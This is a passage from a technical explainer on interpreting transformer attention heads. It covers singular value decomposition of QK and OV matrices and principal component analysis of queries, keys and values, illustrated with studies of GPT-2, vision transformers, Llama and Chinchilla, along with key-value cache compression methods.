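Here the head measures how much of v_k the source token has and writes a proportional amount of u_k at the destination. If u_k and v_k point the same way, the pair copies a feature from one token to another; otherwise it converts the feature into a different one. Since a later head may read u_k, Merullo and colleagues compare these pairs across heads to look for channels between heads.

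### Including the biases

The plain QK and OV matrices leave out GPT-2's biases. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, include them by appending a 1 to every vector, so that x becomes (1, x), with 769 numbers. The QK matrix gains a row and a column:

| | source: 1 | source: x_j |
|---|---|---|
| **destination: 1** | b_Q · b_K | b_Q^T W_K |
| **destination: x_i** | W_Q^T b_K | W_Q^T W_K |

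Multiplying this matrix by (1, x_i) on the left and (1, x_j) on the right gives four terms, which add up to the full score, (W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + b_K). The two terms from the left column add the same constant to all of a destination's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. The term b_Q^T W_K x_j varies with the source but not the destination, so it lets some tokens attract attention regardless of the destination. The enlarged matrix still has rank at most 64, because it equals (b_Q, W_Q)^T (b_K, W_K), where (b_Q, W_Q) and (b_K, W_K) each have 64 rows.

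The OV matrix gains only a column, W_O b_V + b_O/12. The output bias b_O belongs to the whole layer, so Ahmad and colleagues assign a twelfth of it to each head. The attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of the vectors (1, x_j) still starts with a 1, and the new column is added to the output exactly once. Since b_O need not lie in the head's write subspace, the rank can rise to 65, as it does in GPT-2 small.

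The size of the appended number is a convention. Appending 10 and shrinking the bias entries to match changes the singular directions but leaves every score and output the same.

### Strong directions and used directions

Suppose that a head has two pairs with strengths 5 and 1. The destination has amounts 0.2 and 3 along u_1 and u_2, and the source has amounts 0.3 and 4 along v_1 and v_2. The contributions to the score are

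5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3 and 1 × 3 × 4 = 12.

The weaker direction accounts for almost the whole score. The strengths measure how the head would respond to equal amounts of each direction, but the weights alone don't show how much of each direction a text contains. So some researchers choose the directions separately for each prompt, based on how much each contributes to the score.

Contributions can also mislead, because attention depends on the differences between sources. If a second source has amounts 4.3 and 4, it gets 4.3 from the strong pair and 12 from the weak pair. The first source also gets 12 from the weak pair, so that contribution cancels in the softmax. The head attends more to the second source because its score is 4 points higher, and that whole difference comes from the strong pair.

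There is some evidence that weak directions matter in trained models. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a random matrix. Values that follow the law show no sign of learning. Departures from it occur among the largest values, as expected, but also among the smallest. In both ranges, *Small Singular Values Matter* reports considerable overlap between the singular vectors and the directions along which the model's activations vary. A weak direction may therefore be heavily used when the model processes data. However, the comparison covers the weight matrices themselves, not the QK and OV products of single heads.

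### Reading directions as words

Because the vector u_k of an OV pair is in the residual stream, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would favour if the head wrote a large amount of u_k and nothing altered it afterwards. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Millidge and Black (2022) with noticing that the SVD of a transformer's weights often yields interpretable directions, which they interpreted using this vocabulary projection. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* instead takes singular directions from MLP weights, which takes less compute than training a second model to explain the first.

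Ahmad and colleagues give clear examples from GPT-2 small. The top tokens of the strongest direction in head 10.9 include "her", "she" and "herself", and those of a direction in head 9.7 include "His", "he" and "himself". The bottom tokens of a direction are also worth checking, because the head writes a negative amount of u_k whenever the source has a negative amount of v_k.

Vocabulary projection works best for heads near the end of the network, whose output has few layers left to pass through. Head 7.9 affects the answer mostly by changing the queries of name movers, so its directions could look like random words and still have a clear function. The projection also works poorly for the QK matrix, because the head only detects u_k and v_k in the stream and doesn't write them. A pair that responds to a token's position, for example, need not resemble a list of words.

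### Pairs in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) investigated whether patches attend mainly to similar patches. If u_k and v_k in a QK pair are the same direction, patches with a large component along that direction attend to each other. If the two are perpendicular, patches with one property attend to patches with a different one, such as when a patch showing part of an animal attends to the background.

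Pan and colleagues computed the cosine between u_k and v_k for every pair and averaged the results, weighted by strength. Across 16 models from six families, the average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, in some models to zero. It rose again in the last few layers of several models, mostly those trained without labels or with a teacher model.

The sum of σ_k (u_k · v_k) is the trace of the QK matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), so this average is the trace divided by the sum of the strengths. One can compute it without interpreting any pairs, and it doesn't change if the SVD returns different vectors for equal strengths. But, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, using it means assuming that strong pairs matter more, and the example with strengths 5 and 1 shows how that assumption can fail.

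They also measured the attention itself. They used 2,001 images, each with a group of similar objects and one odd one out, and recorded how much a patch attended to its own kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, patches attended mainly to their own kind in early layers and increasingly to other things in later ones. Both measurements show an exception in SimMIM, a model trained to fill in hidden pixels, where attention to similar patches increases in the last layers. Both also show that this increase disappears after further training on classification.

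Pan and colleagues left out the biases, reasoning that they don't depend on the input. The biases themselves don't, but the term b_Q^T W_K x_j depends on the source patch. Their results therefore describe how the contents of two patches interact, and leave out any tendency for some patches to receive more attention from all others.

Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, added data to the weights. They ran 5,000 images through two models with 12 layers each: a ViT that had learned from labelled images and DINOv2, which had learned without labels. They split each patch's vector into three parts:

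- the average over all images and positions
- the average at that position over all images, minus the overall average
- the remainder, which they call content

Substituting these parts into (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j) gives nine products, or six kinds ignoring which side is the query. The researchers could then compute how much of each pair of directions' contribution came from products of content with content, content with position, and so on. Unlike the strengths, this measure accounts for how much of each direction is present in the images.

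In both models, most of the total came from interactions that involve content. DINOv2 relied more on interactions between content and position than the labelled model did, and spread its interactions over more pairs. Most individual pairs specialized in one kind of interaction. In DINOv2's deeper layers, the weaker pairs also carried mostly content, so keeping only the strongest pairs would discard some of it.

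To check the split, Doshi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from its content part, and the classifiers did no better than chance. This is a weak test because subtracting the average at each position gives the content part the same average everywhere, which removes most of what a linear classifier could use. Content could still vary more at the centre of an image than at the edges, for example, and the classifiers would miss this difference.

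### Several functions in one GPT-2 head

*Beyond Components* investigates which singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the enlarged matrices of all heads and MLPs and multiplied each direction's strength by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the masks, to keep the predictions close to the original ones while making the sum of the masks as small as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever a mask removed with the same component from a similar prompt that had a different answer, so that later layers still received realistic vectors. In the QK matrices, they only scaled the directions down.

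They did this for the indirect-object task and two others. In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the greater-than task, it must complete sentences such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. The KL divergence in the table measures how far the masked model's probabilities are from the original model's, and is 0 when they are identical.

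| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Predictions that match the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

Pruning barely changes the results on the pronoun task. On the indirect-object task, accuracy drops by nine points, which is more than the phrase "high-fidelity reconstruction" suggests. On the greater-than task, the masked model agrees with the full one only a third of the time. Each prompt has many correct years, so the masked model may often give a different but valid answer, but checking this would require an accuracy figure.

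The learned masks preserved the predictions much better than keeping the strongest directions did, because a strong direction can be irrelevant to the task. In the pronoun task, the strongest direction of head 11.7 has a strength of 22.07 and favours "herself", "Her" and "her", yet its mask is almost zero. The average amount of this direction that the head detects is 0.755 in "he" prompts and 0.774 in "she" prompts, so the direction favours these words almost equally in both and contributes almost nothing to the choice of pronoun.

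Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 9.6, one of the name movers. Among the 64 directions of its QK matrix, they describe three with different functions:

| Direction, by strength | Mask | What raises the attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.53 | Being the first token of the text, by a factor of 20 to 25 over later tokens |
| 7th | 0.64 | Being a name or other entity (3.5 on average) and not an action word such as "gave" (−4.4) |
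| 28th | 0.97 | Being a name, especially at its first mention |

So although the head has a single job in the circuit's description, copying the remaining name, it chooses its source by adding several signals. The 28th direction has the highest mask of the three, so it is another fairly weak direction that matters. Its label is less certain than the others because "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85. That is below first mentions of names, which score between 4.05 and 5.68, but above the 2.07 that two of the three listed second mentions get. The direction may respond to something broader than names.

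In head 9.9, another name mover, the 16th direction gives a repeated name 2.31 points less than its first mention, which fits the head's task of avoiding "John". Ahmad and colleagues also describe a direction in head 10.0 that favours the indirect object, but it does so in only 54% to 59% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two names at random.

A direction can also look important and have a mask near zero. For the greater-than task, the 26th direction of head 9.1 gives its highest score to the crucial year token in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask is 0.00003. The 32nd direction does so in only 72.7% of prompts and has a mask of 1. Several directions in this head give high scores to the same token, and training penalizes redundancy, so it can remove some of them with little effect on performance. A mask near zero means that the masked model can work without the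 direction, though the full model may still use it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested causation by intervening on the pronoun task. They replaced the amount of each gender-associated OV direction with its average in prompts of the opposite gender, then added the resulting change to the residual stream after the last layer. In "he" prompts, the logit difference in favour of "he" went from 2.53 to −1.10, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions flipped to "she". In "she" prompts, the difference in favour of "she" fell only from 2.84 to 1.01, and 4.7% of predictions flipped. Flipping every prediction required a change twice the natural size in "he" prompts and five times the natural size in "she" prompts.

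The paper's claim of "perfect accuracy" therefore depends on amplification, which makes it a weaker test. If a direction has "she" among its top tokens, adding enough of it just before the unembedding has to raise the logit for "she". The unamplified results are more informative. They show that these directions account for much of the model's preference in "he" prompts and less of it in "she" prompts.

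Ahmad and colleagues admit that some directions remain hard to interpret, and that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate subroutines. They also decomposed each matrix separately and tested only GPT-2 small.

### What the SVD adds by itself

The SVD makes the u's perpendicular to one another whatever the model has learned, but features in superposition aren't perpendicular. Suppose that a head gives a high score to two tokens that share feature f or feature g, where f and g are unit vectors at an angle of 60 degrees. Its QK matrix is f f^T + g g^T. The SVD returns the directions of f + g, with strength 1.5, and f − g, with strength 0.5. Neither is a feature that the head detects, but the first would make it seem to detect a blend of f and g, and the second a contrast between them. The SVD also returns at most 64 pairs, even if the head distinguishes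 more than 64 features.

Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates. Folding the layer normalization gains into the QK matrix leaves all the scores unchanged, but it rescales the axes of the stream, which changes the singular directions.

Another problem arises when two strengths are equal or nearly equal. If σ_1 = σ_2, one can rotate u_1 and u_2 within the plane they span, rotate v_1 and v_2 by the same angle, and get an equally valid SVD. If the strengths are merely close, the directions are unique, but a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two axes as its singular directions. Changing the zeros to 0.01 turns both directions by 22.5 degrees but leaves the plane they span unchanged.

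If an attention head's 64 strengths fall from 10 to 1 by the same ratio at each step, each is less than 4% below the one before, so a little more training could mix neighbouring directions. Interpreting a single direction is safer if its strength differs clearly from those of its neighbours. Otherwise, one should treat the group of directions with similar strengths as a subspace.

Doshi and colleagues describe the pairs as independent channels. They are independent in the sense that the score is a sum over pairs, but the softmax exponentiates that sum, so each contribution's effect on the attention weights depends on all the others. The contributions of different directions can also rise and fall together in real data. In head 9.6, for instance, a name at the start of a text raises the contributions of all three directions in the table.

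### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream at the input, so each head has one QK matrix for all distances between tokens. Llama models use rotary position encoding instead, which rotates the query and the key after W_Q and W_K have produced them. It groups the dimensions of the head into planes, 64 of them if d_head is 128, and turns each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some planes turn much faster than others. Let R_i be the rotation at position i. The score before scaling is

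(R_i W_Q x_i) · (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K x_j = x_i^T (W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K) x_j,

because turning back by i steps and forward by j steps is the same as turning by j − i steps. The head therefore has a different QK matrix, W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K, for each distance.

Take a head with two dimensions, in which W_Q and W_K both multiply the first coordinate of the stream by 2 and the second by 1, and ignore all other coordinates. At distance zero there is no rotation. The QK matrix pairs each of the two coordinates with itself, with strengths 4 and 1. At a distance where the plane has made a quarter turn, the relevant part of the matrix is

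| | source 1 | source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **destination 1** | 0 | −2 |
| **destination 2** | 2 | 0 |

Now the head compares the destination's first coordinate with the source's second, and the destination's second with the source's first. Both comparisons have strength 2, so the singular directions are no longer unique.

The head still reads the same two coordinates, however, and this holds in general. Like any invertible re-mixing of the head's dimensions, the rotation leaves the null spaces and row spaces of W_Q and W_K unchanged, because it acts after the projection. Distance changes how the head pairs and weights the directions it reads, but not which subspaces it reads. The OV matrix doesn't change, since the model never rotates the values.

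For a Llama head, one therefore has to choose a distance between tokens before decomposing the QK matrix, or repeat the SVD for several distances. The plain product W_Q^T W_K is the matrix for distance zero, so it describes only how a token attends to itself.

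## Principal component analysis of a head's queries, keys and values

Principal component analysis uses the queries, keys and values that a head computes on real text, after any rotation. An SVD of weights also covers inputs that the head may never receive, and an SVD of a Llama head's QK matrix describes only one distance between tokens at a time.

### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and the token positions. To study how name mover 9.9 picks a name, one would take its queries at the final "to" and its keys at the names. Queries from every token would mix this job with whatever else the head does.
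2. Run the model and store the vectors. One needs many more of them than the head has dimensions, since n vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions.
3. Subtract the mean, separately for queries, keys and values.
4. Compute the covariance matrix C = Σ (q − q_μ)(q − q_μ)^T / (n − 1), where q_μ is the mean query. It is d_head by d_head. Its eigenvectors are the principal components p_1, p_2, …, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them.
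5. Plot the cumulative share of the variance against the number of components. If the variances are 6, 2, 1 and then many tiny ones that add up to 1, the curve reads 60%, 80%, 90% and creeps up to 100%. Researchers often keep the components before the point where the curve flattens.
6. Project each vector onto the first two or three components and colour the points by something known about the prompt, such as which name comes first. PCA never saw this label, so clusters that match it are evidence that the vectors carry the information.
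7. Map the components back to the residual stream.

For the last step, note that a query's coordinate along p is

p · (W_Q x) = (W_Q^T p) · x,

so W_Q^T p is the direction of the residual stream that sets this coordinate. For a key component the direction is W_K^T p. A query component also has a counterpart on the source side: moving the query along p changes the score of source j in proportion to p · k_j, which is (W_K^T p) · x_j plus a constant from the bias. In a model with rotary encoding, a component of the rotated queries corresponds to W_Q^T R_i^T p, a different direction at each position i.

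Adding W_Q^T p to the stream does not generally move the query along p alone. If W_Q multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1, then p = (1, 1) gives W_Q^T p = (2, 1), and adding that to the stream changes the query by (4, 1). The smallest change to the stream that moves the query by exactly p is W_Q^T (W_Q W_Q^T)^−1 p, which is (0.5, 1) in this example. This is the right vector for an intervention, while W_Q^T p is the right one for measuring what the head detects.

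Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, followed most of these steps for three heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The heads' output grows as a text approaches a target length. Each prompt for the PCA contains consecutive random strings of equal length, and the model has to predict when the third string ends. The researchers took keys at the mark that closes the second string, for string lengths from 5 to 49 characters, and queries at each position in the third. The three heads share a single key matrix, so there was one set of keys and three sets of queries.

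When projected onto three principal components, the keys lay on a curve ordered by length and the queries lay on a similar curve ordered by position. For two of the heads, the curves aligned so that the key for a given length was most similar to the queries at about that position. For the third, the queries matched keys for somewhat longer lengths. So the heads compare the length of the last string with the position reached in the current one. The number of components is not a count of the features a head reads, since length is a single quantity but its curve bends through at least three dimensions.

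Dunefsky and colleagues measured the similarities on the full centred vectors, so the alignment does not depend on keeping three components. To test causation, they replaced all the activations at the closing marks with those from prompts with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This shows that the closing marks hold the length the model uses, but an intervention on the three plotted components would be needed to show that the heads read it only through them.

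### Weights and inputs together

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the vectors x that the head receives. The covariance matrix of its queries is then

C = W_Q Σ W_Q^T.

If the inputs varied equally in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity, and PCA of the queries would return the left singular vectors of W_Q. Real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose that W_Q multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, while the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first and 2 along the second. The first coordinate has the larger singular value, but the queries have standard deviations of 0.3 and 2, so the second coordinate holds 98% of their variance.

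A head's queries can therefore be nearly one-dimensional even when its query matrix is not. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies heads that attend mainly to tokens a fixed distance back and have queries and keys close to rank one. It compares these queries and keys with the heads' inputs and weights, and concludes that the low rank must come from how the inputs and weights interact. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, each token's embedding already lies mostly along an almost one-dimensional principal subspace of W_Q and W_K.

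PCA is useful because it depends on the inputs, but this also limits what one can conclude from it. If a direction has no variance in the sample, the head may be unable to read it, or this text may never use it. Only the weights can show which. PCA of the queries also doesn't show which keys they match, whereas each pair of singular vectors of the QK matrix links a direction at the destination to one at the source.

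### Splitting the score into four terms

Centring is harmless for keys but not for queries. To see why, write q = q_μ + q_δ and k = k_μ + k_δ, where μ marks the mean and δ the deviation from it. Then

q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ.

The first two terms add up to q · k_μ, which is the same for every source. Call it c, after the division by √d_head, and let s_j be the rest of source j's score. The softmax gives

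e^(s_j + c) / Σ_l e^(s_l + c) = e^c e^(s_j) / (e^c Σ_l e^(s_l)) = e^(s_j) / Σ_l e^(s_l),

so c has no effect on the attention weights.

As an example, suppose the mean query is (2, 1) and the mean key is (10, 0). One destination has the query (3, 3) and can attend to two sources, with keys (11, 1) and (9, −1).

| Term | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| q_μ · k_μ | 20 | 20 |
| q_δ · k_μ | 10 | 10 |
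| q_μ · k_δ | 3 | −3 |
| q_δ · k_δ | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 36 | 24 |

Of the first source's 36 points, 30 are irrelevant. The last two terms each contribute 6 to the difference of 12. The third term, q_μ · k_δ, changes a given source's score by the same amount at every destination. An analysis of only the centred queries would miss it.

The large mean key in this example is realistic. *SageAttention* (2024), a paper on running attention with 8-bit numbers, describes each token's key as a large bias shared by all tokens plus a small token-specific signal. Subtracting the mean key before rounding preserves more of the signal and, apart from rounding, leaves attention unchanged. *SageBwd* (2026) finds that the same subtraction is necessary for stable pretraining with low-precision attention. Without centring, the first principal component would mostly capture this shared bias, which has no influence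 on where the head attends.

In models with rotary encoding, one has to subtract the mean from the rotated keys. If k_μ is instead the mean of the unrotated keys, its contribution to the score is (R_i q) · (R_j k_μ), which depends on the distance between the tokens and doesn't cancel.

The mean value doesn't cancel either. As *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) notes, adding the same vector to every key leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but adding a vector c to every value adds c to the attention output. The head would write an extra W_O c to the residual stream at every destination. We can still centre the values to study how they vary, but a faithful replacement for the head must add the mean back.

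### Answer letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied this analysis to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had used much smaller models, such as GPT-2 small. They tested Chinchilla on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four answers labelled A to D. The prompt ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token had to be a letter. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters did about as well as chance, while the large one scored 68% with five worked examples in the prompt. For the circuit analysis, they used prompts without worked examples, from six topics on which the large model did well.

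Lieberum and colleagues first looked for the components that directly raise the logit of the correct letter, and found 32 heads and 13 MLPs that account for 80% of the total positive effect. Some of these heads, which they call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the label of the correct answer and copy it to the output. Earlier heads have already moved information about the correct answer's text to the last token, where it shapes these heads' queries.

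To find out how a correct letter head selects its letter, they ran 1,024 prompts and stored the head's keys and values at the four labels and its query at the last token. They split the dot products into the four terms and averaged each term over the 256 prompts for each correct letter. Only q_δ · k_δ identified the correct letter, so the term that centring the queries would hide does not help identify the answer in these heads. They suggest that the mean query instead separates labels of any kind from the rest of the text.

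They pooled the centred queries and keys and computed one SVD, since the score compares the two in the same space. They left the values uncentred. In every correct letter head, the curve bent at three components, which held roughly 65–80% of the variance of the queries and keys and 80–90% of the variance of the values. Plotted along those three components, the keys of head L40 H62 (head 62 of layer 40) formed four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each correct letter pointed towards the matching cluster but were more spread out. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this spread represents the model's uncertainty about the answer.

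The researchers also tested whether the three components, which capture most of the variance, are sufficient to reproduce the heads' behaviour. They first replaced the heads' queries, keys and values with their three-dimensional versions, which made no substantial difference to the heads' direct contributions to the output. They then took two prompts with different correct answers, computed the attention from the low-rank queries and keys of one, and inserted it into the run on the other, at the last token only. This moved the model towards the first prompt's answer just as much as attention from the full 128-dimensional vectors did. On these questions, then, the heads can choose a letter without the remaining 20–35% of the variance.

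The number three owes a lot to the dataset, however. Each prompt contributes one key for each of four letters. Four points minus their average always fit into three dimensions, because the four differences add up to zero. If each letter had exactly the same key in every prompt, three components would hold 100% of the key variance in any head that tells the letters apart, and the percentages below 100 measure how much the vectors vary within a letter. Ten possible answers could have produced up to nine components. The arrangement within the three dimensions is more informative. The letters could have lain along a line in the order A, B, C, D, which would take only one dimension, but a tetrahedron keeps every pair of letters apart. (The separation is imperfect: in every correct letter head, the average queries and keys of at least two letters overlapped significantly.)

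Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace encodes "nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. With different separators between the answers, or without the opening sentence about a highly knowledgeable AI, the low-rank attention did as well as before. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the low-rank attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the same directions as the original clusters, but they were shorter, so they gave smaller score differences. The subspace therefore seems to hold both something general about order in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. Alternatively, they note, the list feature itself may work less well with labels that rarely occur as a list in the training data.

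The attempt with the numerals 1 to 4 failed, but it is a poor test of the subspace. Chinchilla did badly on those prompts even with all its dimensions intact, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Lieberum and colleagues found, more informally, that these heads barely attended to the numerals, even though the values there looked normal. If the full head doesn't contribute to the task, we can learn little about the removed dimensions by comparing it with its low-rank version.

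The dependence on the sample is even clearer for the values. They appear to encode which letter the token is, since the head has to raise that letter's logit. There is no reason to expect a subspace computed from four letters to include the direction for "O", and low-rank values did perform poorly with new labels.

So a subspace found on a narrow dataset can be sufficient for that dataset but only part of what the head uses on slightly different text. The perfect match between low-rank and full attention on the original prompts did not reveal this, because those prompts vary only in ways the subspace covers. The study provides no evidence about what the heads do in ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues also compare PCA with methods that train a direction to match a proposed feature. PCA is less likely to produce a spurious direction that merely fits the proposal, but more likely to miss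 a subspace that matters.

### High variance without influence

PCA can also fail when the sample is perfectly representative. Suppose that a head has two dimensions, and its keys have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Its queries vary only along the second axis and are always zero along the first. The first principal component of the keys is the first axis, with 100/101 or 99% of the variance. But the score is

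q · k = 0 × k_1 + q_2 k_2 = q_2 k_2,

so that component has no influence on any score.

If a query is (0, 3) and two keys are (12, 1) and (−8, −1), the dot products are 3 and −3. After division by √2, the softmax gives the first source 98.6% of the attention. The first coordinate of the keys holds 99% of their variance, but if we keep only that coordinate, both dot products become zero and each source gets 50%.

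Pooling queries with keys, as in the Chinchilla study, doesn't reliably help. If there are as many queries as keys and the queries' variance along the second axis is also 1, the pooled variances are 50 and 1, and the first axis still accounts for 98% of the total. The explained-variance curve doesn't reveal the problem in either case.

The percentages are partly arbitrary because one can re-mix a head's dimensions without changing any attention score. For example, one can divide the keys' coordinate along an axis by 10 and multiply the queries' coordinate along the same axis by 10.

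| Change | Key variance, axis 1 | Key variance, axis 2 | Share of axis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Axis 1: keys ÷ 10, queries × 10 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Also axis 2: keys × 10, queries ÷ 10 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Attention is the same in all three rows, but PCA of the keys gives the wrong direction in the first row, no preferred direction in the second, and the right direction in the third.

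Engineers have run into this problem when compressing the key-value cache, because storing each key in fewer dimensions requires knowing which dimensions the queries use. In *KQ-SVD*, Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025) compared three ways of choosing the dimensions, none of which subtracts the mean: an SVD of the keys alone, an SVD of the queries and keys pooled together, and an SVD of the table of all dot products between queries and keys. They prove that, for a given number of dimensions, the table's SVD gives the smallest possible squared error in the dot products. The SVD of the keys alone matches it only if the strongest singular directions of the keys and of the table span the same subspace.

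They then measured the difference in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. They computed each head's dimensions from 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on 32 new sequences. The SVD of the keys alone reproduced the keys best, as it must, but the SVD of the table had the lowest error on the scores and the heads' output in every model. The gap was larger in the models whose heads share keys. So in trained models too, the directions in which keys vary most partly differ from those that matter for attention, though less drastically than in the two-dimensional example.

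Lesens and colleagues also show that the pooled method depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying all keys by a constant β and dividing all queries by it leaves the attention unchanged, but as β grows, the keys dominate the pooled data and the method approaches an SVD of the keys alone. In Llama2-7B, the errors of the pooled method and the keys-only SVD were almost indistinguishable at β = 10. The shares of 65–80% in Chinchilla therefore depend on the size of the queries relative to the keys, and with another scaling the SVD might have picked a different subspace. The tests with low-rank attention still hold, because they checked the effect of the subspace that Lieberum and colleagues found.

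The same freedom affects plots of queries and keys together, and the visualization tool *AttentionViz* (2023) makes use of it. It shifts all of a head's keys so that they have the same centre as the queries, and scales one set up and the other down so that points close together in the plot tend to be query-key pairs with high attention. In some heads of GPT-2, it found that the average lengths of queries and keys differed so much that the unscaled plot was hard to interpret. A gap between the queries and the keys in such a plot can therefore be an artefact of scale and offset.

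### Weighting the keys by the queries

If the queries determine which differences between keys matter, they should also determine how PCA measures those differences. Suppose that we replace a key k by an approximation and the error is e. The score of this key changes by q_i · e for query i, before the division by √d_head, and the total squared change over all queries is

Σ_i (q_i · e)² = e^T C_Q e, with C_Q = Σ_i q_i q_i^T.

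An error in a key, however large, does not change the attention scores if it lies along a direction in which no query has a component. *AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) minimizes the change in scores over all keys.

1. Compute C_Q from the queries.
2. Multiply every key by the square root of this matrix, C_Q^(1/2).
3. Take an ordinary SVD of the weighted keys and keep the strongest r directions.
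4. Multiply the result by C_Q^(−1/2) to return to the original coordinates.

The ordinary SVD is optimal in step 3 because the squared length of the weighted error, C_Q^(1/2) e, is exactly e^T C_Q e.

In the two-dimensional example, every query has the form (0, q_2), so C_Q has a single nonzero entry, the sum of the squares of q_2. The weighting sets the first coordinate of each key to zero and multiplies the second by the square root of that sum. The first component is now the second axis, with 100% of the variance. (C_Q has no inverse here. Abdali and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity so that step 4 always works.)

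The weighting also removes the arbitrary scale. If we re-mix the head's dimensions, replacing q by M q and k by M^−T k, then C_Q becomes M C_Q M^T. For any two keys k and k′, the dot product after weighting becomes

(M^−T k)^T (M C_Q M^T) (M^−T k′) = k^T C_Q k′,

which is what it was before. The singular values depend only on these dot products, so every re-mixing gives the same percentages, apart from the effect of the small added multiple of the identity. In all three rows of the table above, weighted PCA would assign the second axis 100%.

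Abdali and colleagues call C_Q the query covariance, although they don't subtract the mean query. This helps when studying attention, because C_Q divided by the number of queries is approximately the covariance matrix plus q_μ q_μ^T, so it includes the preference q_μ · k_δ that centred queries would miss. They don't centre the keys either, since they want to reconstruct them. For studying why a head attends to one source over another, it is better to subtract the mean key before the weighting, because otherwise the first component may capture an offset that cancels in the softmax. With centred keys and uncentred queries, the weighted PCA covers exactly the two terms of the score that differ between sources.

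Abdali and colleagues tested the weighting on an artificial head, built so that its queries mostly ignore the directions in which its keys vary most. With four dimensions, an ordinary SVD of the keys gave a relative error of 0.976 in the dot products, so it captured almost nothing, while the weighted version gave an error of 0.267. In one head of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, keeping half the dimensions gave errors of 0.141 with the ordinary SVD and 0.013 with the weighted one. One head of a small model is little evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that the problem can be hard to notice. The ordinary and weighted singular values in this head fall at a similar rate, so the two explained-variance curves look much alike even though the subspaces differ tenfold in error.

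They also compared whole models with half the usual cache on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts. The figures are average scores.

| Model | Full cache | Ordinary SVD | Weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 36.7 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 43.3 | 51.8 |

These gains come from keys and values together, since the method weights both.

For the keys, *AttSVD* and *KQ-SVD* both minimize the squared error in the table of dot products, so they would choose the same subspace given the same queries and keys. Abdali and colleagues nonetheless present *AttSVD* as a distinct approach. The main difference is that *KQ-SVD* computes one subspace per head from a fixed sample of text, while *AttSVD* computes a new one for each prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 60% of the cache, *AttSVD* scored 47.8 on LongBench and *KQ-SVD* scored 45.2, compared with 48.5 for the full cache. The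 methods also treat values and recent tokens differently, so the choice of text may not explain the whole gap. But the gap fits the Chinchilla results with new labels, where a subspace computed from one kind of text covered only part of what the head needed on another.

When several heads share keys, the keys' principal components depend on which heads' queries are used to weight them. Lesens and colleagues prove that stacking the queries of the whole group is best for compression. The resulting directions are those that matter to the group as a whole, and a head that reads something unusual may have little influence on them. To study one head, it makes more sense to compute C_Q from that head's queries alone, so the same keys can have different components for each head that reads them.

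Values need a different weighting. Ordinary PCA counts every token's value equally, even if hardly any token attends to it. Abdali and colleagues weight each value by the total attention its token receives, a_j = Σ_i A_ij. In the same SmolLM2 head, this reduced the relative error of the output from 0.154 to 0.012 with half the dimensions. This weighting ignores W_O, which may shrink some directions of the value and stretch others. To include W_O, one can apply PCA to W_O v_j, the vectors the head can write to the residual stream. Re-mixing the value dimensions doesn't change these vectors.

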